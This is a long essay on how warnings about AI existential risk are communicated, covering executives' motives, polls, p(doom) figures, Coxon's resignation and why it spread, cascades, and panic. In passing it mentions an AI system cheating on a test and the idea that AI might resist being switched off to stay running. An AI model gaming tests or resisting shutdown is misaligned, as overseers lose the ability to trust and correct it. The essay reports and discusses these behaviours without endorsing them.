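Others suspected *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* reports that Vice-President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" for so many AI companies to beg for regulation. Rahm Emanuel, a former chief of staff to Barack Obama, asked whether big companies were trying to stifle competition, according to Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?*. Rules that a large company can easily afford to follow may stop a start-up from competing with it.

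AI executives can benefit from a warning and still mean it, because people find it easy to believe what suits them. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. GZERO Media thinks the executives have some legitimate concerns but exaggerate them, in some cases subconsciously. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on Amodei's essay, takes Amodei's worry at face value because readers can find flaws in his proposal whether or not he is sincere.

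The timing of the warnings can't show whether the planned share sales motivated them, because they came shortly before the sales but also shortly after the Hugging Face hack. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023, so they didn't invent the concern for investors in 2026.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reports. This test is mainly useful if a company passes it, because even a sincere executive might not slow down alone for fear of falling behind. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere one has a 20% chance of slowing down alone, compared with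 2% for an insincere one. If the company slows down, the listener's estimate that the executive is sincere should rise from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall only to 45%.

The evidence from the companies' behaviour is mixed. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* doubted that anyone was willing to slow down. But The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its security incidents. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both decisions look expensive, but a company might pause a run to fix its security, or postpone a share sale because it expects a better price later.

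Amodei's own proposal would require less sacrifice. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he is hardly arguing against his own interest by calling for it. The commitment on evaluators is better evidence, provided that the evaluators can publish negative findings about Anthropic.

Other evidence would help to tell the explanations apart.

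- **Private statements.** If executives say the same things in internal messages as in public, they are probably sincere. After Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that he "took the group chat public", according to Business Today (2026). This suggests that some staff already talked this way among themselves, but says little about the executives.
- **Sales material.** The advertising charge would be stronger if companies used the danger to win customers or investors. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials, and the themes he found included empowerment and efficiency.
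- **Lobbying.** A company bent on capture would support rules that burden small rivals and resist those that expose its own systems. Drafts of laws and records of meetings could show which rules it tried to change.

None of this would show whether the warning is true, because an executive can be right or wrong about the danger regardless of whether they are sincere.

### Whom people trust about AI

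Distrust of AI executives is widespread. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Two earlier polls asked about individual executives. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports on one that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine AI leaders to handle AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a release from a consultancy, gives net ratings from 1,566 registered voters, where a negative figure means that more voters viewed the executive unfavourably than favourably.

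| Executive | Young adults who distrust him (unwire.hk) | Net rating among voters (Veleonis) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 65% | −3 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | about 75% | −33 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | about 70% | −66 |

Amodei did better than Altman in a poll of voters but slightly worse in a poll of young adults, so there is little sign that his years of public warnings had earned him trust. Both polls predate his September essay.

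Yet most people did not dismiss the executives' warnings. In the Politico poll of 13–15 September, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). People may distrust executives to behave well and still believe them that their own product is dangerous, as the criminal's readers did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). An executive's warning may therefore increase support for regulation without increasing trust in the executive.

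It is less clear whom people do trust. Veleonis asked voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59% chose none or were unsure. 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Among the young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to write the rules, 36% preferred a body of independent experts, and 8% wanted no regulation.

Independent scientists are a natural choice of speaker. In a 2024 Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, though the question covered scientists in general. But agreement among scientists doesn't always persuade the public. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food, which about 88% of scientists in one survey considered safe, compared with only 37% of Americans in 2014. The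 article argues that people also judge the institutions that develop, sell and regulate a technology.

These polls measure general trust. To find out who should deliver a particular warning, researchers would need to show people the same text attributed to different speakers, such as Amodei, a former employee, and a professor with no ties to the industry. The closest evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups, where an account of the Hugging Face hack worked better with conservatives than warnings from executives did.

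### How certain to sound

Speakers often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people, using facts such as unemployment figures and the rise in global temperature. Some participants read only an estimate, while others also read a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One experiment used readers of the BBC News website, so the finding doesn't depend only on people who had signed up for a study.

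This supports giving a range rather than calling a danger "somewhat uncertain". But statisticians can measure unemployment, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement on which experts disagree. In a review published the same year, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or good effects on audiences, but disagreement among experts tended to have bad ones. Speakers on AI risk often have to admit both kinds of uncertainty, so van der Bles's result may be too reassuring.

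Confidence helps a speaker until people learn that the speaker was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in a court case. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. When a detail turned out to be false, witnesses who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had admitted doubt, and could end up less believable.

In later experiments, Tenney and colleagues (2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in manner. Both impressed people at first. After learning how the speakers had performed, people thought less of those who had *said* they would do well than of cautious speakers, but they still preferred those who had only *looked* confident to the cautious ones. Because a steady voice contains no claim that people can check later, following Soares's advice to speak without embarrassment carries less risk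 than making a confident prediction.

People can punish overconfidence only if they find out about it. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that when information about advisers' accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying that information when an adviser sounded confident. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, so people who speak overconfidently about AI may keep their influence for years.

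Their nearer predictions are easier to check. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027. He wrote that a takeover of the internet could become possible, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if none happened by then, but many listeners will remember the date without the "could". A speaker who gives a date should also say what would show the prediction was wrong.

### What a 10% p(doom) means to a listener

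After Coxon resigned, his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. GZERO Media reported his estimate as "somewhere around" 10%, and The Straits Times reported it as "more than 10 per cent". Listeners may not notice the difference because they first have to work out what the number means.

People find even familiar probabilities hard to interpret. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, but forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten such days. There is no similar set of cases to count for extinction. A person with a p(doom) of 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. If that risk were spread evenly over a decade, it would be about 1% a year.

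Whether a 10% risk sounds alarming depends on what the listener expected. Someone who had never considered the danger may be horrified, while someone who expected 24%, the average in the AI Impacts polls, may be relieved. Others will round it down to "probably not" and stop listening. A speaker who wants listeners to act should explain why a one-in-ten chance justifies the remedy, since they may not work this out themselves.

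Quoting several experts can also confuse people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with industry leaders at about 10–25%. These figures don't show what most experts think, because people become well known partly for holding extreme views. A listener who doesn't realise this might take the middle of the range, 50%, as the typical view. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

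A complete statement could be: "I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years if companies carry on as they are. That figure is my judgement rather than a measurement, and many researchers would give a lower one." This gives the outcome, the time frame, the condition and the source of the number.

### A talk at Harvard

A March 2026 survey suggests that newcomers and specialists may respond differently to the same case for AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

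About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Average change, in percentage points | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 | 60% | 0% |
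| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 | 0% | 20% |
| All 89 | 89 | +6 | 33% | 7% |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. The median answer moved up by one range, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers.

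The fall among self-described experts is very weak evidence, because it comes from two people and could result from each choosing the next range down. They claimed expertise in the arguments and were not necessarily AI researchers. Experts may have moved less because they had already heard the case, or because they could judge it better.

The audience was self-selected, and 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin moderated, so some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous. Some answers may also not have been real estimates. The median answer before the talk was the range labelled "roughly a coin flip", and Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in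 1999 that people often say 50% when they mean they don't know.

The results fit the idea that a long conversation with counterarguments can shift the views of newcomers who are willing to listen. They don't show that Soares would have had the same effect on a randomly chosen audience, or that another speaker would have done worse.

### What AI researchers find convincing

AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, but many know little about the arguments for existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, the method behind modern AI. About two-thirds were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

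Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people saw AI as a tool its users can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The groups disagreed about whether people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. On a five-point scale of agreement that they could, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

The usual argument against relying on an off switch is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or did not know what it meant. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, so Field recommends that speakers begin by explaining the concepts. That may help, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so unfamiliarity may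 not be what makes others unconcerned.

A speaker can get researchers to take catastrophic AI risk seriously without changing their minds about how likely it is. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. But only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

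Most of the direct evidence about which messages researchers prefer comes from interviews that Vael Gates conducted with about 100 AI experts in 2022. According to Field, machine-learning researchers preferred material written for people like them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. These preferences don't show which material changed their minds. In Field's own survey, each person read one of four passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. With at most about 28 people per passage, the survey could reliably detect only large differences, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

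Researchers may already be worried about AI automating their own work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. A speaker could therefore begin with what AI systems already do in a laboratory and ask what would happen if they did more, without claiming to know how fast progress would be.

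### Matching the speaker to the audience

No experiment has compared the combinations in this table, which are a starting point for choosing a speaker and a message.

| Audience | Speaker | Certainty | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | An independent scientist, or an insider who has given something up | Sure about what has happened, open about what might follow | One documented incident, how it could become worse, and one request |
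| People who distrust the technology industry | Someone they already trust who has no stake in AI | As above, and willing to say that companies may profit from the warning | Evidence that doesn't depend on an executive's word |
| Officials | A technical expert without company funding, with an insider available for questions | A range, with its date and conditions | A short brief, with the evidence in an appendix |
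| Colleagues at an AI company | A peer who knows the system | Exact about what they saw, tentative about its cause | The test results or logs, and the decision they affect |
| AI researchers | Another machine-learning researcher | A probability with its assumptions, and what would change it | Methods, failed tests and the best counterarguments |

A campaigner who has an hour with machine-learning students might ask a researcher to speak instead. The researcher could show them how an AI system cheated on a test, let them suggest harmless explanations, and discuss which of these a further experiment could rule out. The researcher could hold off on giving a p(doom) until someone asks for it.

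Executives can't be independent of their companies, but they can make their warnings easier to believe. They can state what they stand to gain, announce something their company has already done, and let outside evaluators answer questions about it without needing the company's approval. The public will learn more from any disagreement between the executive and the evaluators than from another joint statement.

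## Why some warnings spread

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than similar earlier warnings from more senior researchers. There are at least five plausible explanations, and research on how beliefs spread suggests that luck may explain much of the difference.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and little known when he resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the long first stage in which an AI model acquires its general knowledge. He gave his reasons in seven posts on X, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and racing to build AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his central claim that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all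 by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

Many summaries made Coxon's argument sound broader than it was. He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the safety work fake.

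Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff have to stay for six before they own any, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's value, which answers the charge of advertising better than a simple denial would. But he still owned shares in OpenAI.

By the next day, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic had backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".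 Dario Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon's central claim was about what people in the industry believe, so his colleagues could confirm it, though they could not settle whether the fear is justified.

The first post had more than 150 million views two days after the resignation and 169 million by 13 September. A view is one appearance on a screen, so these figures count some people several times and include people who disagreed or scrolled past. Other signs of interest are stronger. According to the Hindustan Times article, readers opened Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI more than ten times as often as usual. Nate Soares's publisher told him that his book had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually did in a week.

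Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg describes this as a shift in the *Overton window*, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold. He also cites "over 100 million accounts on X" as a sign, but that figure is the number of views.

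### Earlier warnings

| Speaker | What they said | How they said it | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought | A newspaper interview after leaving Google | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | At OpenAI, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | A post after resigning | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from AI and other risks | A post on leaving Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
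| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030, and its makers believe this | Posts, a newspaper article and television interviews | 169 million in five days |

Seniority can't explain the difference. Hinton has a Nobel prize and Leike had led a safety team at OpenAI, while Coxon had neither credential. Coxon also wasn't the first insider to make the accusation. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions.

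In the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post, Leike complains about a company's priorities, although Lichtenberg calls the post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma's best-known phrase didn't single out AI. Coxon named the outcome, gave a date and said that insiders privately agreed. A reader with no knowledge of the industry could understand and repeat this, so the wording may have mattered as well as the circumstances.

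### Five explanations for one event

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger about data centres. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects earlier polls that show how quickly opinion had changed. In one national series, support for a local data centre fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%.

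That explains why Coxon did better than Hinton or Leike, but it is a weaker explanation of why he did better than Sharma, because in the month Sharma resigned, 70% of Wisconsin voters already thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also argues that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are distinct kinds of opposition. Someone worried about a higher electricity bill will not necessarily find a warning about superintelligence more believable.

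The summer's security incidents came between Sharma's warning and Coxon's. PBS reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack and a similar announcement by Anthropic came about a week apart. These announcements made Coxon's claim easier to picture. But most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the hack, so it can't have directly prepared most of the public for the claim. It may have prepared the journalists, politicians and technology workers who shared Coxon's posts.

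Others credit the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had said. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". The computer scientist and author Cal Newport had heard former employees make such claims since 2023. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he says he found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. But the replies could also have drawn attention because the original post was already spreading.

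Coxon's lost shares probably contributed little to the initial spread. When Axios reported the loss, the post already had more than 115 million views, about two-thirds of the total it reached by 13 September. The resignation was visible from the start, but Leike and Sharma had resigned too, so resigning alone may not explain the spread.

The last explanation is chance. An influential account may have happened to share the post at a busy hour, or there may have been little competing news. The best evidence that luck can matter this much comes from an experiment with music. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided some of the participants into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. All eight groups started with no downloads, yet different songs became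 hits in different groups. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

All the conditions were present at once in September 2026, so that case alone can't show which explanation is right, and nobody can rerun it to find out. Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's. If hostility to data centres, the incidents and the colleagues' replies had each tripled the audience, together they would have multiplied it by 27. One lucky early share could have had the same effect. Adding the three earlier warnings doesn't solve the problem, because there are still more explanations than cases.

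Better evidence could come from an hour-by-hour record of views, which could show whether the post spread faster after Hubinger replied. Researchers could also show different groups the same resignation post, with or without a colleague's endorsement or a mention of lost equity, and count how many people in each group share it.

### How copying starts

In an *information cascade*, people rationally copy others' earlier decisions instead of following their own judgement. Economists developed the idea in 1992.

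Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Readers judge it privately and are right 70% of the time. They then decide one after another, in public, whether to endorse it. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Readers who find the evidence evenly balanced follow their own judgement.

Dana thinks the warning is sound and endorses it. Eli agrees and does the same. Farah thinks it is unsound, but she can infer that two people judged it sound. Her judgement cancels out one of theirs, which leaves one in favour and a 70% chance that the warning is sound, so she endorses it anyway. The fourth reader realises that Farah would have endorsed it whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her decision. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as she was.

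Even if a million more people endorsed the warning, their endorsements would add no evidence to Dana's and Eli's, as when experts copy one another. An observer who understood this would put the chance that the warning is sound at about 84%.

The same process can spread an unsound warning. There is a 9% chance that its first two readers are both wrong (0.3 × 0.3) and a 49% chance that they are both right. Otherwise they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the next reader is in the same position as the first. The chance that readers end up copying endorsements is therefore 9 ÷ (9 + 49), or about 16%. A sound warning has the same 16% chance of ending in general rejection, so a couple of early readers can determine which of two equally sound warnings spreads and which is rejected.

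Such a cascade is also easy to break. If a respected analyst publishes a criticism that deserves as much weight as two readers' judgements, the odds return to even and people go back to relying on their own opinions. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory by having students guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. In some rounds, students copied earlier guesses that were wrong.

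Unlike the readers in the model, real readers can give reasons, and they share things because they find them funny or infuriating. The model is still a useful warning against treating the size of a crowd as a measure of the evidence.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a less rational process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. In an *availability cascade*, people who hear about a danger find it more plausible and talk about it, so more people hear about it. Some people also join in because they don't want to seem indifferent, even if they privately doubt the danger. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is the alarm in the late 1970s over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, where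 they argue that people were more afraid than the evidence justified.

Lichtenberg notes that an availability cascade can amplify a true claim as readily as a false one. The reach of Coxon's warning therefore makes it neither more nor less credible than Sharma's, so calling the reaction a panic doesn't answer Coxon's argument.

### How a warning changes on the way

Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) studied how a risk message changes as people pass it on. Their topic was triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical in some soaps and toothpastes. The first person in each chain of ten read about its benefits and harms and told the second person about it, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the versions in different chains grew less alike.

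Participants passed on their overall sense of danger better than they passed on the facts. They tended to reshape the message to fit their existing view of the risk, and this affected the next person's judgement. In computer simulations based on this pattern, small initial leanings grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them. A balanced account could therefore become alarming as it spread through one group and reassuring as it spread through another.

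A repost on social media keeps the original words, unlike a retelling in these chains. But Coxon's warning also spread through conversations, headlines and television clips, where people can easily drop details. Coxon had named some remedies. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* mentions agreements between rival companies to control the pace of development, and CTech's *Gambling with our lives* mentions a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. People left these out and repeated the shorter message that insiders think AI could kill everyone.

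In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the *social amplification of risk* framework to explain why some hazards cause far more public concern than experts think they deserve, and others far less. They described journalists, scientists, officials, campaign groups and friends as "stations" that can strengthen or weaken a signal about a hazard. The public response then has its own effects, such as new rules or lost sales, which spread outwards.

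Coxon's warning fits this description well. Reporters, television presenters and the singer Sheryl Crow passed it on. A pastor in Miami got questions about AI at a Bible study. After customers raised their worries, a compliance-software company decided to review all its risk-management systems. Sharma's warning passed through the same kinds of stations but mostly faded. The framework can describe both outcomes afterwards, but a speaker can't use it to predict which one will happen.

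Discussion among like-minded people can also push them further in the direction they already leaned. This is called *group polarization*, and it happens partly because they mostly hear arguments for their own side. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought about 60 people in Colorado together in small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change and two other political topics, the liberal groups had become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

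A warning can therefore produce opposite reactions in different groups. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the head of the campaign group PauseAI told readers of LessWrong to drop everything, while the chief executives at a Bay Area event agreed that the threat wasn't serious. This is consistent with group polarization, though nobody measured either group's views beforehand.

American opinion on AI risk has divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Group discussion may have contributed, but so may politicians and news outlets that gave the two sides different messages.

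### Did opinion change?

With so much attention, one might expect a large shift in opinion after 8 September. The polls show at most a small one.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% in August (Reuters/Ipsos) | 39% in September (Reuters/Ipsos) |
| AI is advancing or developing too fast | 63% in February (Pew) | 64% in a poll published in October (AP-NORC) |
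| Human extinction from AI | 27% "likely" in May–June (The Argument) | 33% "high risk" in October (Ipsos) |
| AI as a leading issue | 6% put it in their top two in May–June (The Argument) | 1% named computers or technology as the top problem in September (Gallup) |

Only the first row compares answers to the same question from the same pollster. The September poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, according to The Straits Times. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4 points, so the three-point rise could be due to chance. The question also asked about AI's effect on society now, so someone who had just become afraid of extinction might not change their answer.

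The strongest sign that concern rose is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September. In it, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Even if concern did rise, Coxon may not be the cause, because the executives called for a slowdown only four days after he resigned. Concern was also growing beforehand. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

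AI apparently did not become a priority for voters, although some of Gallup's September interviews may have taken place before the warning.

Support for action was high afterwards, but the polls don't show whether it had increased, because they have no earlier measurements to compare with. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

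None of these polls is later than October, so they can't show whether any rise lasted until December. A pollster could find out by repeating the September questions word for word.

The warning may have changed politicians' behaviour more than public opinion. A legislator who had privately worried about extinction could now mention it, knowing that the warning was common knowledge among colleagues and voters. But the attention did not quickly lead to a law. The House of Representatives went into a seven-week recess that month, and Understanding AI described legislation as unlikely before the new year. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

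### Preparing for any audience

Coxon consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons and gave interviews on the day he resigned, but he told reporters that nobody had expected the posts to spread so far. They got 169 million views, which a speaker can't arrange in advance. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations and joint statements over safety since 2023, and only one had this kind of reach. The true odds of a warning spreading this far are lower, because the list leaves out warnings that nobody noticed.

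Anyone thinking of resigning in protest should therefore ask whether it would be worth doing if their post got a million views, as Sharma's did, or only a few thousand. They would lose the same salary and shares either way.

Preparing for a huge audience is still sensible, because there is no time to do it later. Coxon's post got almost 90% of its first five days' views in the first two days. The most important thing to prepare is an answer to "what should we do?" In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes an arts reporter asking her that question in a group chat, and complains that Coxon didn't answer it. The complaint is slightly unfair, since Coxon had suggested remedies. But the arts reporter had no power to ban anything, or to do what Coxon directly urged researchers at AI companies to do, which was to "call for different conditions".

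When a speaker doesn't say what should be done about a risk, other people propose their own answers. Some social media users told readers to phone their legislators, PauseAI called for a global treaty, and Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic would keep training models. A speaker who prefers a particular remedy should have one action to suggest to ordinary listeners and a more detailed proposal for officials. If the speaker doesn't know what remedy to recommend, they can say so and direct people to someone working on one.

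A warning should state the danger and the request in the same sentence, because people may leave out a separate request when they repeat the warning. "Congress should require independent tests of AI systems that could escape human control" is less striking than "AI could kill us all", but it is harder to shorten without noticing that the request is gone.

Speakers should also expect people to ask for proof. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what competition would lead to. Saying this in the first post would have made clear that he was warning about the industry's direction, not exposing a hidden offence. He could also have mentioned in that post the shares he was giving up and the ones he was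 keeping.

Colleagues willing to confirm a claim can decide beforehand what they are able to say. If the speaker discusses this with them, it is safer to disclose the conversation than to let a critic discover it, because some people suspected a coordinated campaign behind Coxon's resignation. The speaker should also check the political calendar and plan a later event, such as a briefing on the day legislators return from recess, since the warning may no longer be news by then.

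## When a warning does harm

A warning about AI can be true and still do harm. It might cause panic, make people less likely to believe a later warning, or help push an unstable person towards violence. Campaigners also worry that a few people's extreme tactics will discredit other campaigners, and that talk of how powerful AI could become attracts people who want to build it. Panic is the least likely of these harms, although officials have often acted out of fear of it.

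### Panic

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company running it did not tell residents, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. According to *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), the company was trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Sociologists have looked for this kind of panic for decades and have found very little of it.

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes two common meanings of "panic". One is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people drop even the strongest social rules, as when parents abandon their children. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told Clarke that its nearly 700 field studies contained only a few marginal cases of panic behaviour.

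In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people. Most of the roughly 1,200 people in the main room queued calmly for the exits until smoke and flames came in. Some then screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not fight one another to get out. Clarke concludes that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner, so calm was more dangerous than panic, as in the smoke-filled room experiment.

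Two radio programmes are closer to a warning about AI, because they described a danger that listeners couldn't see. An American play in 1938 presented a Martian invasion as news and became famous for causing mass panic. Quarantelli points out that at most 12% of its audience believed the story at all, and that the accounts of people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. But a survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

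In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess argue that researchers should pay more attention to people in power, who may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Still, it suggests that an official who wants to withhold a finding about AI to keep people calm should have to show evidence that releasing it would cause panic.

Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. Quarantelli leaves out financial panics, which work differently. Withdrawing money from a bank is sensible if enough other customers are about to do the same, so a rumour can cause a run even if everyone stays level-headed. Someone who warns that AI systems could break into banks should therefore take more care than someone who warns about extinction.

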